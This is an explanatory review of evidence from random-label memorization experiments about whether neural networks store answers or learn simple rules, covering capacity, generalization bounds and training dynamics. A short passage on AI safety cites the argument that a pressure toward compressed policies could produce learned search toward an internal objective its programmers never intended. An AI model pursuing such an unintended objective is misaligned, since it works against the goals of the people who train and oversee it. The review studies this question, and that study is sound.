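# Random-label memorization as evidence about simplicity pressure in neural networks

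## The question: stored answers or a rule?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A training procedure repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the network's outputs match a collection of examples. Modern networks are usually overparameterized, meaning that they have more parameters than they need to fit the examples, so in principle they could memorize them. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard image classifiers to fit random labels, showing that networks can also memorize in practice. Yet the same classifiers do well on new images when they are trained on real labels. A network trained on real data might hold a large store of answers, a short procedure for working them out, or some of each.

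### Training and test error

Supervised training uses inputs paired with correct answers, called labels. CIFAR-10, a dataset common in this literature, holds 60,000 small color images, each in one of ten classes (airplane, frog, truck and so on). A network that assigns inputs to classes is called a classifier. To train one, a programmer first picks a loss, a number that grows as the network's outputs depart from the labels. Gradient descent then computes which direction to move each parameter to lower the loss, moves them all a small step, and repeats. The usual form, stochastic gradient descent, computes each step from a small random batch of examples instead of the whole dataset, so each step takes less computation but is less exact.

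The fraction of training examples that the classifier gets wrong is its training error. Since the aim is to classify inputs that played no part in training, experimenters hold some examples back and measure the error on those as well. This test error estimates what Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, call the true risk: the probability that the classifier mislabels a fresh example from the same source. A classifier generalizes if it does well on fresh examples, and the difference between its true risk and its training error is the generalization gap. A small gap is no praise by itself, since a classifier that guesses at random has almost no gap and is useless. (Zhang and colleagues use "generalization error" for the gap, which can confuse a reader who expects it to mean the error on new data.)

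Early in training, training error and test error usually fall together. Later, training error may keep falling while test error stalls or rises, because the network has begun to fit peculiarities of its training examples. This is called overfitting, and label noise (wrong or unpredictable labels) makes it worse. *Fundamentals of ML*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, gives the example of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, some of which are mislabeled. A network that learns to fit a 4 labeled as a 9 may then misread similar 4s.

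Noise also sets a lower bound on the gap between training error and true risk. Suppose label noise makes even the best possible classifier err on a fraction *q* of fresh examples. A network that interpolates, meaning it fits its training data perfectly, noise included, has zero training error. Its true risk is at least *q*, so its gap is also at least *q*, however much data it is trained on. Statisticians traditionally took a perfect fit to noisy data as a sign that something had gone wrong.

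### A table and a rule for the same task

An 8-bit number is a whole number from 0 to 255, written as eight binary digits. One way to tell whether such a number is even is to use a lookup table, which stores a separate one-bit answer for each of the 256 inputs. Another is to use a compact algorithm, which computes many answers from a short shared rule. Here the rule is to read the last bit, and the number is even if that bit is 0.

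The table and the rule are both right on all 256 inputs, so nobody could tell them apart from their answers. But for 64-bit numbers, the table would grow to 2^64 entries, about 18 billion billion, while the rule would stay the same.

They also differ in what happens when the examples run out. Suppose a learner sees the right answers for 100 of the 256 numbers. That fills 100 entries of the table and leaves 156 blank. There are 2^156 ways to fill the blanks, all of them with zero training error, and for any number outside the training set exactly half of them give "even". The online textbook page artint.info's *Limitations* puts the point generally: with *m* yes-or-no inputs a full table takes 2^*m* bits, *n* training examples fix *n* of these, and the others are free. If every way of filling the blanks were equally likely to be the truth, no learner could expect to beat any other on unseen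 inputs. (This is a version of the "no-free-lunch" theorem.)

So a learner that generalizes must have some basis for choosing among solutions that all fit the examples. Machine learning researchers call this its inductive bias, a usage close to Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition, which Gordon and desJardins quote in their work on selecting biases. The bias has to suit the task. A learner could store the 100 answers and, for an unseen number, copy the answer of a stored neighbor. If "neighbor" means the next number up or down, the learner will always be wrong, because even and odd numbers alternate. If it means a number that differs in one binary digit, seven of the eight possible neighbors have the right answer.

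That learner is a table with a small rule attached, which is a reason not to draw the contrast between stored answers and rules too sharply. A single lookup table does not generalize, because no entry affects how it answers any other input. *Learning and Memorization* (Chatterjee, 2018) describes a related method that arranges many small tables in layers, gives each access to only a few inputs, and trains them by memorization alone. On several tasks made from MNIST and CIFAR-10, the layered tables scored well above chance on new examples, and they could also memorize random data.

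### Capacity, preference and measure

Much of the confusion about memorization comes from treating separate questions as one. One of these questions is whether the network has the capacity to store the whole table. We can test this by training it on a task that has no rule, such as 256 answers chosen by coin flips, and checking whether it reaches zero training error. If it does, it has the capacity, but the test doesn't show whether it would store the answers or learn the rule on a task that has one, such as evenness.

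The question about preference is which solution training arrives at when the network could represent several that fit equally well. Any tendency to arrive at the simpler one is a simplicity pressure. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that large capacity and a preference for simple solutions sit together quite comfortably, and shows it with polynomials, which are much easier to inspect than networks. Wilson fits a curve with terms up to a very high power of *x*, and adds to the loss a penalty

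Σ γ^*j* · *w_j*², with γ > 1,

where *w_j* is the coefficient on the *j*-th power. Since γ^*j* grows with *j*, high powers cost more than low ones. When the data lie on a straight line, the fit is a straight line, though countless wigglier curves pass through the same points. When the data are pure noise, a 150th-order polynomial of this kind fits the noise perfectly. In a further comparison, across three problems and a range of dataset sizes, a 15th-order polynomial with the penalty did as well as or better than both a 2nd-order one and a 15th-order one without it.

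The example proves that a model can have room for a table and still favor a rule. It cannot prove that neural networks do the same, because Wilson added the penalty on purpose. In a network, any such preference may come from the architecture or from gradient descent itself, without anyone intending it. Zhang and colleagues point to a simple case in linear models. Suppose a model has two parameters and one training example, which it fits exactly whenever *w*₁ + *w*₂ = 2, so infinitely many pairs fit. Gradient descent from (0, 0) changes both parameters equally and stops at (1, 1). It reaches the minimum-norm solution, the fitting pair closest to zero, even though the loss has no term that favors small parameters.

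The pair (2, 0) also fits and uses only one parameter, so many people would call it simpler than (1, 1). Whether the chosen solution is simple therefore depends on the measure of simplicity, and several are in use.

- Parameter count is the number of adjustable numbers in the model. It is easy to obtain and a poor guide to flexibility. As Sterkenburg and colleagues note, the family of curves sin(α*x*) has a single parameter, α, and yet there are arbitrarily large sets of points that it can sort into two classes in every possible way.
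- Weight norm is the length of the parameter vector, usually the square root of the sum of the squared parameters.
- Smoothness is how gently the output changes as the input changes. A function that jumps up and down to catch each noisy point scores badly.
- Description length is the number of bits it takes to write the function down in a stated code. Its ideal form is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the function. No method can compute this exactly, so researchers use computable stand-ins such as the size of a compressed file.
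- Share of parameter space is the fraction of all parameter settings that produce a given function. If someone set the parameters at random, a function with a large share would turn up often. The blog post Infinite Faculty's *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* describes work by Valle-Pérez and collaborators in which simpler functions turned up exponentially more often than complex ones.

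No theorem makes these measures of simplicity agree in general, so a finding that training leads to small weights, for example, does not show that it leads to short programs. Some researchers decline to choose between the measures. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026), a study of how much of a network's initial bias survives training, is explicitly agnostic about which one is right.

Description length is the measure that comes closest to the contrast between a table and a rule, and it has a direct link to generalization. Wilson uses an old result that holds for any code fixed before anyone looks at the data. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of *n* independent training examples, a classifier that takes *K* bits to write down satisfies

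true risk ≤ training error + √( (*K* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n* ).

For evenness, with 100 random examples, zero training error and δ = 0.05, a full table has a *K* of about 256. The guarantee is then a true risk below 95 percent, which is worthless because coin flips would give 50 percent. If the code can express "read the last bit" in 10 bits, the guarantee improves to about 22 percent. Random answers almost never allow such a saving. There are 2^256 possible tables but fewer than 2^246 descriptions shorter than 246 bits, so fewer than one table in a thousand has a description that saves more than 10 bits.

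The weakness here is that a rule's length depends on the code used to express it. If the same numbers are written in base 3, the last digit no longer determines whether a number is even, and one has to check whether the sum of all the digits is even. The artint.info page makes the same point with logical formulas that are a single symbol in one vocabulary and a large decision tree in another. Changing the programming language changes any function's Kolmogorov complexity by at most a fixed amount, but for a function this small, that amount could outweigh everything else.

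Sterkenburg and colleagues build an objection on this. They argue that classical learning theory ties good generalization to the simplicity of a whole class of models, meaning that the class cannot fit arbitrary data. Newer accounts tie it instead to the simplicity of the individual model that training selects, which depends on the choice of language. They grant that bounds like the one above exist, but reply that these are tight only when the models that fit the data happen to be short in the chosen code, which is an assumption about the world. They seem to be right about the explanation of generalization, because the formula does not explain why models that fit real images should be short in any particular code. Experiments can still address the narrower question of whether gradient training tends to find solutions that are short in a stated code, without settling why short solutions predict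 well.

### Why the answer matters

The question matters for AI safety. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that a pressure toward compressed policies would favor learned search, in which the trained network itself searches for options that score well on an internal objective, possibly one its programmers never intended. At first sight, networks that memorize random labels look like evidence that no such pressure exists.

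## Fitting random labels: the 2016 experiment

Zhang and colleagues adapted a randomization test from classical statistics. They trained a network on real data, then replaced the labels with random ones and trained the same architecture again with the same settings. Only the first run can produce a network that generalizes. So what the two runs share, including the architecture, number of parameters and training procedure, cannot be enough to explain generalization.

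They prepared CIFAR-10 in six ways:

- True labels: the original data.
- Partially corrupted labels: with probability *p*, a label drawn at random from the ten classes replaces an image's own label.
- Random labels: every label is random.
- Shuffled pixels: one random rearrangement of the pixels, the same for all training and test images.
- Random pixels: a different rearrangement for each image.
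- Gaussian: noise in place of each image, with the same mean and variance as the original data.

Each image kept the same random label in every epoch (one pass through the whole training set). For example, a picture of a dog that was randomly labeled "airplane" kept that label until training ended.

The experiment used reduced versions of Google's Inception and the older AlexNet, both convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. It also included a version of Inception without batch normalization, an operation that rescales each layer's outputs during training. The other networks were multilayer perceptrons, which lack this built-in structure and had one or three hidden layers of 512 units. Zhang and colleagues did not retune any settings for the random labels. The results below are for networks trained without explicit regularization (deliberate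 measures against overfitting).

| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 9.78% | 85.75% |
| Inception without batch normalization | 1,649,402 | 100% | 10.12% | 82.00% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.82% | 9.86% | 76.07% |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 10.48% | 52.39% |
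| Perceptron, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 99.34% | 10.61% | 50.51% |

With ten classes, guessing achieves a test accuracy of about 10 percent. Random labels took longer to fit than true ones, but only by a small constant factor. The networks also fit images of pure noise, and began to fit these sooner than real images with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because noise images lie further apart than photographs of the same kind of object, which makes it easier to give them arbitrary labels.

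ImageNet is a much larger test, with 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 classes. With random labels, and again without retuning, the full-size Inception V3 reached 95.20 percent accuracy on the training set and 0.11 percent on the test set. With true labels, it reached 99.53 percent and 59.80 percent.

Regularization did not stop the networks from memorizing random labels. Zhang and colleagues tried three kinds: data augmentation (training on cropped, flipped or recolored versions of the images), weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and dropout (switching off random units during training). With dropout and weight decay, Inception V3 still fit 91.18 percent of the random ImageNet labels. The small Inception fit all of CIFAR-10's random labels with weight decay and over 99 percent with data augmentation, though the latter required a changed decay setting and more epochs. On the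 true ImageNet labels, the three regularizers together raised Inception V3's test accuracy from 59.80 to 77.84 percent, but even without them the network was far above the 0.1 percent expected from random guessing.

AlexNet was the exception, failing to converge on random labels when trained with weight decay. With the same weight decay, it fit the whole training set with true labels and scored 77.36 percent on the test set. In this one case, penalizing weight norm prevented the network from fitting random labels but not true ones, as a simplicity pressure measured by norm should. But Zhang and colleagues tried only the default penalty strength, and a run that fails to converge does not prove that no fit with small weights exists. The other networks fit random labels under weight decay, so the penalty cannot be the general explanation.

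### Room for the table

A random label from ten classes carries log₂ 10, or about 3.32, bits of information. The random labels of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images therefore take

50,000 × log₂ 10 ≈ 166,000 bits

to write down. Spread over the small Inception's 1,649,402 parameters, that is 0.1 bit per parameter, and programs usually store each parameter in 16 or 32 bits.

Storing a random label for each of ImageNet's 1,281,167 training images takes 1,281,167 × log₂ 1000, or about 12.8 million bits. In *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015) report that their network has less than 25 million parameters, so storing all the labels would take slightly more than half a bit per parameter. Storing only the labels the network got right would take a little less.

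These sums cover only the capacity needed to store the labels. A network must also work out from the pixels which label belongs to which image, which takes capacity that the sums leave out. On CIFAR-10, the small Inception had enough capacity for both, since it fit random labels to all 50,000 images. A table of the true labels is no longer than a table of random ones, so the network could have memorized the true labels too. If it learned a rule from them instead, it did not do so for lack of parameters.

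Zhang and colleagues also prove that a much smaller network can hold any such table. Take *n* distinct training inputs, each a list of *d* numbers, and any *n* target values. A network with two layers and 2*n* + *d* weights can match them all. Its output for an input *z* is

*c*(*z*) = Σ *w_j* · max(⟨*a*, *z*⟩ − *b_j*, 0),

where *j* runs from 1 to *n* and ⟨*a*, *z*⟩ is the weighted sum of the numbers in *z*, with the *d* weights in *a*. To build it:

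1. Choose *a* so that each training input gets a different value *x* = ⟨*a*, *z*⟩, and number the inputs in increasing order of *x*.
2. Place the *n* thresholds *b_j* between these values, so that *b*₁ < *x*₁ < *b*₂ < *x*₂ and so on up to *b_n* < *x_n*. Unit *j* now outputs zero for every input that comes before the *j*-th.
3. Set the weights *w_j* in order. Only unit 1 is active on the first input, so *w*₁ is whatever gives the first target. Units 1 and 2 are active on the second input, and since *w*₁ is already fixed, *w*₂ makes up the difference. Carry on to *w_n*.

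Suppose three inputs have *x* values of 1, 2 and 3, the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the targets are 1, 0 and 1. The first input requires 0.5*w*₁ = 1, so *w*₁ = 2. The second requires 1.5 × 2 + 0.5*w*₂ = 0, so *w*₂ = −6, and the third gives *w*₃ = 10 in the same way. Each new weight corrects the difference between the earlier units' total output and the target.

This network is in effect a lookup table. Every training example has its own threshold and weight, so each new example adds two parameters, and the *d* numbers in *a* hold no information about the labels. For an unseen input, the output depends on where the input falls along an arbitrary direction. CIFAR-10 images, cropped as in the experiment, have 2,352 numbers each, so this network would need 102,352 parameters, about a sixteenth of what the small Inception has. The proof shows only that suitable weights exist, and gradient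 descent may reach a quite different solution, so the evidence that gradient descent can memorize comes from the experiment.

### Why the capacity bounds become empty

Many results in classical learning theory bound the generalization gap by something like √(*c*/*n*), where *n* is the number of training examples and *c* measures the capacity of the whole class of models. If the class can fit only a few of the possible labelings, a good fit to the training data is unlikely to be luck.

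The best-known measure of capacity is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can sort into two groups in every possible way. If a network can fit every labeling of its *n* training inputs, its VC dimension is at least *n*, and √(*c*/*n*) is at least 1. The gap can never exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative. Fitting one random labeling does not prove that the network could fit all of them, but the construction above proves this for two-layer networks that are wide enough.

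Rademacher complexity is closer to the experiment itself. For a class *H* of functions with outputs between −1 and 1, and training inputs *x*₁ to *x_n*, it is

R̂(*H*) = E_σ [ sup_{*h* ∈ *H*} (1/*n*) Σ σ_*i* *h*(*x_i*) ],

where each σ_*i* is +1 or −1 by a fair coin flip. In words: flip a coin for each input, find the function in the class that best matches the flips, record the match (1 if perfect, about 0 if no better than chance), and average over many rounds of flips. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, use accuracy on random labels as a practical estimate of this quantity, and state the standard bound that goes with it. With probability at least 1 − δ, every *h* in the class satisfies

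true risk ≤ training error + R̂(*H*) + 3√( ln(2/δ) / 2*n* ).

A network that fits random labels perfectly has R̂(*H*) close to 1. Put in zero training error, 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, and the bound guarantees a true risk below about 102 percent. The small Inception's test error was about 14 percent. (The formula is for two classes and CIFAR-10 has ten, but Zhang and colleagues note that two-class versions of the task behave the same way.)

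Uniform stability is a property of the training procedure rather than the class of models. *A Selective Overview of Deep Learning* (2019) defines a procedure as ε-uniformly stable if replacing one example in any training set changes the expected loss on any input by at most ε. The average generalization gap is then also at most ε. Moritz Hardt, Benjamin Recht and Yoram Singer used this in *Train faster, generalize better* (2015) to bound the gap for stochastic gradient descent.

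The definition applies to all training sets, including those with random labels, for which the gap on CIFAR-10 is about 0.9. So ε is at least that large for this training procedure, and since ε does not depend on the labels, the guarantee for true labels is no better. *Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) addresses this with a weaker notion of stability that takes the source of the data into account. Zhang and colleagues had already mentioned weaker notions of this kind, but said they were hard to use.

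Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why the random-label test rules out one defence of the capacity bounds. The defence is that a network's nominal capacity is irrelevant because gradient descent might reach only a small and simple part of what the architecture can express. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2021) call the size of this part the effective capacity in *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, their update of the paper. If the reachable part were simple, the gap between training error and true risk would be small on any data. Random labels force a high true risk, so the training error would also have to be high, but it was close to zero.

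The classical theorems still hold, since they guarantee generalization when capacity is low but do not predict failure when it is high. The argument also does not affect bounds that depend on the particular function training selects, such as the description-length bound in the previous section. Some researchers hold that generalization theory of this kind already covers the result.

### Shallow networks and kernel machines

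Two years before the random-label test, *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2014) reported that network size was a poor measure of capacity. Its experiments used networks with a single hidden layer, no regularization and increasing numbers of units. On MNIST, 32 units were enough for zero training error, but test error kept falling with more units, even though on the traditional view these could only add room for overfitting.

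Larger networks might have had lower test error because they could express the true relation better. To rule this out, Neyshabur and colleagues trained a tiny network (4 hidden units for MNIST, 16 for CIFAR-10) and replaced every label in the data with that network's prediction. Test error still fell as the networks grew past the size needed to fit the training data perfectly, even though a tiny network could now represent the task exactly. The same happened when they then randomized 5 percent of the labels.

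They argued that most parameter settings that fit the data perfectly would generalize very poorly, and that training must therefore steer toward those with low complexity, perhaps in the sense of small weight norm. This claim about which solutions training favors is stronger than the random-label test can support. They admitted that they did not know the right measure of complexity.

The puzzle is not even special to neural networks. A kernel machine predicts by comparing a new input with every training example. Its output is

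*f*(*x*) = Σ α_*i* *K*(*x_i*, *x*),

where *K* measures how similar two inputs are and α_*i* is a coefficient for the *i*-th training example. Solving *n* linear equations gives the *n* coefficients that fit all the labels exactly, and the result is the minimum-norm solution in the space of functions that belongs to *K*. It is a more refined version of the learner in the previous section that stored answers and copied them from neighbors.

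Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, trained kernel machines to a perfect or near-perfect fit on six real datasets and found that they did well on test data. Even with 80 percent of the labels corrupted, machines that fit every label stayed well above chance on the test set. The paper also proves that, for a common type of kernel, fitting noisy labels makes the norm of the solution grow almost exponentially with the amount of data. Most available guarantees on test error get weaker as the norm grows, so they also become too loose to be useful.

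They compared two similarity measures. With the Laplacian kernel, exp(−‖*x* − *z*‖/σ), fitting random labels took 7 epochs on MNIST, compared with 4 for the real labels, and 21 instead of 8 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. With the smoother Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖*x* − *z*‖²/2σ²), it took 873 epochs instead of 20 on MNIST and 1,066 instead of 46 on SVHN. Yet the two kernels generalized about equally well, so in this setting at least, how readily a learner fits noise is a poor guide to how well it does on real data.

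It is uncertain how far the parallel extends to deep networks. Belkin later wrote in *Fit without fear* (2021) that it was still unclear whether kernels could conclusively explain generalization in neural networks, because some networks train in regimes that no fixed kernel describes.

### Capacity without preference

Suppose one learner always picks the shortest program that fits its training data perfectly, and another stores the training labels in a table and guesses at random on all other images. If both are trained on 50,000 images with random labels, the first will almost certainly end up with a program about as long as the table, because random labels rarely compress. Both will score 100 percent on the training set and about 10 percent on the test set, as Inception did.

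The random-label test therefore establishes capacity but is silent on preference: it cannot distinguish the strongest possible simplicity pressure from none at all.

When trained on true labels, Inception scored 85.75 percent on CIFAR-10's test set. A table with its blanks filled at random would score 10 percent, so training must favor some ways of filling the blanks over others. The runs with partially corrupted labels support the same conclusion. At every level of corruption, the networks fit all the labels, including the wrong ones, and test error rose only gradually toward 90 percent. A single network can evidently store arbitrary answers for some images and still learn what the rest have in common.

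Good test accuracy does not require a compact algorithm, so it does not show that the networks found one. Zhang and colleagues also tried kernel machines on CIFAR-10. With a Gaussian kernel on raw pixels, test accuracy was 54 percent, slightly better than either perceptron. When they first passed the images through a convolutional network with 32,000 random filters, it rose to 83 percent, within three points of the unregularized Inception. Such a machine learns only a set of coefficients for its stored training examples. The rest of its success comes from a good measure of similarity, which the designers chose in advance.

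Small norm does not fully explain generalization either. On MNIST, a different preprocessing of the images halved the kernel machine's test error, from 1.2 to 0.6 percent, while the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390. Norms computed from different versions of the input are not strictly comparable, but the example still shows that a smaller norm need not mean better generalization. Zhang and colleagues concluded in 2016 that nobody had yet found a precise formal measure by which these enormous networks are simple.

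Their 2021 update lists tighter bounds, studies of the bias built into gradient descent, and the discovery of double descent as later developments, but still describes a full mathematical account as out of reach. A commentary in the same journal, *Why Don't Today's Deep Nets Overfit to Their Training Data?*, adds that several newer measures of a trained network's complexity had seemed to track generalization until an extensive comparison found the correlation fairly weak.

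In the later paper *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 convolutional networks on the same random labels for CIFAR-10, each from a different random starting point. The networks came to agree almost perfectly on the training images. On unseen images, they grew more confident as training went on but disagreed more and more with one another. Their answers on unseen images therefore depended on their starting points, so they can't all have been copying the label of the nearest training image by the same measure of distance.

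With true labels, disagreement stayed low. High accuracy forces some of this agreement, which makes it weaker evidence for a shared rule. Two classifiers that are each right on 85 percent of images must agree on at least 70 percent of them, whatever rules they use.

Attri and Guth also measured how wide a network has to be to memorize. For random labels, the required width grew roughly as the 0.4 power of the number of images. Because the parameter count grows roughly with the square of the width, ten times as many random labels required about six times as many parameters. This is close to what one would expect of a lookup table, whose storage grows in proportion to its number of entries.

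A network trained on true labels can still retain details specific to each image. Becker and colleagues trained a vision transformer, a more recent type of image network, on the real ImageNet labels. They added a second output layer to predict a random label for each training image from the network's internal features, and kept this task from influencing those features. With 100,000 possible labels, the added layer predicted about 70 percent correctly. The same layer failed when given features from an untrained network. Learning the real task had made individual images easier to tell apart, but this does not show that the network relied on image-specific details to classify them.

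## What a network does while it memorizes

A network that has fitted random labels returns the stored label for every training image, as a lookup table would. In a real table, though, each entry has its own place, so writing one doesn't affect how easily another can be written. An arbitrary entry is also no harder to write than a sensible one. Experimenters can test whether networks share these properties by measuring how fast the networks learn different kinds of labels and by examining their layers afterwards.

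### Patterns before noise

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, compared training on real data, on real images with random labels, and on images of pure noise. In one test they trained a perceptron for a single epoch from 100 different starting points and counted how often it got each of 1,000 examples wrong. On real data, it got many examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. On pure noise, error rates varied between images only about as much as chance would produce, so the images were all equally hard, as they would be if the network stored each one separately. On real images with random labels, error rates varied somewhat more than chance would produce, which suggests that the network was using something the images had in common.

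They then gave random labels to between 20 and 80 percent of the training images. The network learned the common patterns first, so its accuracy on held-out images with true labels peaked before it had fit most of its training set, and fell as it went on to fit the random labels.

To find out whether the learned function also became more complicated, they introduced the critical sample ratio. Take a held-out image *x* and consider all the images that differ from it by at most *r* in any pixel. If the network puts one of these, *x̂*, in a different class, then *x* is a critical sample. In symbols, there is an *x̂* such that

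‖*x* − *x̂*‖_∞ ≤ *r* and arg max_*i* *f_i*(*x*) ≠ arg max_*j* *f_j*(*x̂*),

where *f_i* is the network's score for class *i*. The critical sample ratio is the fraction of held-out images that are critical. Arpit and colleagues set *r* to 0.3 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, a change nobody could see. Since they could not try every nearby image, they searched for one using the network's gradients plus some random noise, so the measured ratio is a lower bound.

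The ratio was higher for noisier datasets, and it rose sharply when a network went from fitting the patterns to fitting the random labels. This is good evidence that fitting noise takes a more jagged function. But the ratio measures smoothness, and a jagged function can have a very short description. Evenness is an extreme case, because changing a number's last binary digit always changes whether it is even, yet the rule is only a few words long.

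Fitting noise also took more capacity and more time. On MNIST, about 4,096 hidden units per layer were enough to reach the best held-out accuracy on clean data, but larger networks did better when some of the training images were noise. This trend did not appear with random labels on CIFAR-10. Adding training examples lengthened training much more when the examples were noise, presumably because a new real example mostly repeats what the network has already learned.

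Standard regularizers failed to prevent memorization in the experiments described in the previous section. Arpit and colleagues varied the strength of several regularizers and found that some slow memorization much more than they slow learning. Dropout did this best, especially when combined with adversarial training, which adds slightly altered images chosen to cause errors. Dropout lowered training accuracy on random labels while hardly affecting validation accuracy on real ones.

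### Why shared patterns are cheaper

Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, offer an explanation based on how gradient descent combines examples. Each update uses the average of the examples' gradients. Where the gradients of many examples agree, they add up, while averaging divides a change that helps only one example by the number of examples.

Their toy case is a linear model with six weights and four training examples. Each example has one feature that no other has, and all four share the sixth feature, which always matches the answer. The first two are

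(1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1) → 1 and (0, −1, 0, 0, 0, −1) → −1,

and the other two follow the same pattern. Starting from zero, the average gradient is four times as large for the shared weight as for each private one, so the shared weight grows four times as fast. An example is fitted once its private weight and the shared weight add up to 1, so training stops at 0.2 for each private weight and 0.8 for the shared one. Given a fifth example with a new private feature, the model outputs 80 percent of the right answer. If the shared feature is removed from the data, each private weight has to grow to 1, and the output for the fifth example is 0.

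With the shared feature present, two other solutions fit the four examples, a table, (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0), and a pure rule, (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1). Gradient descent instead stops at the minimum-norm solution, (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0, 0.8), which has a squared length of 0.8, compared with 1 for the rule and 4 for the table. The rule has the shortest description, since only one of its weights differs from zero. So even in this tiny model, where the shared pattern is easier to learn than the private ones, training does not find the solution with the shortest description, because it keeps a small weight on each private pattern.

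To test the idea on real networks, Chatterjee and Zielinski measured how many examples in a sample of 50,000 benefit from a training step on one of them. For ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, the number was around 20 for most of the time the loss was falling. When they replaced the images with noise, it was one or two. AlexNet fits the theory less well. At the peak, each noise image helped about 40 others, although the peak for real images was more than twice as high. A breakdown by layer showed that noise images did pull the first layer in unrelated directions and that the later layers had raised the average, which is a reasonable explanation but one made after seeing the result.

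Researchers also tested the supposed cause directly by clipping the most extreme per-example gradients for each weight in every batch. This weakens any change that only a few examples support. On MNIST, strong clipping greatly reduced a network's ability to fit wrong labels but did much less harm to its learning of true ones.

### The price of one more label

Attri and Guth, whose work on network width appeared in the previous section, also measured how many times a network must see each image before it has learned the label. They trained a convolutional network on between 3,125 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images in three conditions: true labels, random labels, and random pixels in place of each image. The number of presentations per image is simply the number of epochs. The number needed to reach 95 percent training accuracy closely followed

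*t*(*n*) = *a* + *b*/*n*,

where *n* is the number of training images. The value of *b* was nearly the same in all three conditions, between 72,000 and 78,000, but *a* was not. The last two columns of the table give the value of the formula with *b* set to 75,000.

| Condition | *a* | Presentations per image, 3,125 images | Presentations per image, 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 10.3 | 34 | 12 |
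| Random labels | 34.7 | 59 | 36 |
| Random pixels | 29.4 | 53 | 31 |

The number of presentations needed to fit each image fell as the training set grew, even when the images were random pixels, which have no edges or textures in common. The number would have stayed the same if the network stored each answer independently, like a table with separate entries, and risen if the images competed for space. Training on one image must therefore make it easier to fit others.

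Multiplying the formula by *n* gives the total number of presentations, *an* + *b*. On this reading, a network needs about 75,000 presentations whatever the task, plus about 10 for each image with a true label or 35 for each image with a random one. The initial 75,000 presentations amount to about 700 updates at the batch size used, and may be what the network needs to get from its random starting weights to a state in which it can tell images apart. After that, each additional random label takes as many presentations as the one before, just as in a table. The result therefore contradicts independent storage, but it may be only at the start of training that learning some images makes others easier to learn.

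Attri and Guth do not identify the mechanism. They ran each setting once and offer the formula only as a summary of their measurements. With a fixed batch size, larger datasets also get more updates per epoch, with 463 for the largest and 29 for the smallest. When they raised the batch size and learning rate along with the dataset size to keep the number of updates per epoch roughly constant, the training needed per image still fell for both true and random labels. For random pixels, this reduction disappeared on the larger datasets, and some runs failed to fit all the images within 100 epochs.

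This trend is also the opposite of the one Arpit and colleagues found, in which larger datasets took more epochs to fit perfectly. Their networks may have been closer to the limit of their capacity, where competition for space would matter more, but this is a guess. The extra training time that noise requires also varies between experiments. In *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) found that a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, fit random CIFAR-10 labels not much more slowly than true ones.

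On images outside the training set, memorizing networks behave much more like tables. As the previous section described, the 20 networks that Attri and Guth trained on the same random labels came to agree on the training images but not on unseen ones. The researchers also trained 20 networks on random pixels. They measured disagreement by the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

*H*(*p̄*) − (1/*M*) Σ *H*(*p_m*),

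where *p_m* is the set of class probabilities given by network *m*, *p̄* is their average over all *M* networks, and *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The divergence is zero if all the networks give the same probabilities, and largest if each is certain of its answer but the answers are spread evenly over the classes.

With random labels, the networks at first disagreed even on the training images and came to agree only as they finished memorizing. Across different starting points, each class was equally likely to be predicted for any one unseen image. With random pixels, the networks disagreed about as much as if each had picked its answers independently at random. Tables with their blank entries filled at random would give roughly the same results. *Neural Network Memorization Dissection* (2019) had earlier summed up a similar contrast by saying that networks have one way to learn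 and many ways to memorize. The difference also appears inside the networks. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, describes a comparison in which the deep layers of generalizing networks resembled one another much more than those of memorizing networks did.

### What the layers learn from random labels

Memorizing random labels can help a network learn other images, which would not happen if the network were only a table of its training images. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) trained a VGG16 network on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels and then on 25,000 different images. Between the two rounds, they scaled the weights back to their original norm, because large weights can speed up training by themselves. In some settings, the first round made the second one faster, whether the new labels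 were real or random. In others, it made the second round slower.

Maennel and colleagues traced part of the benefit to the first layer, whose filters each respond to a small patch of the image. After training on random labels, the filters varied along the principal components of the patches, which are the directions in which the patches vary most. They proved this for an idealized case in which the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution centered on zero. The proof relies on symmetry. Neither the random labels nor the starting weights favor any direction, so any direction the trained weights favor must come from the inputs.

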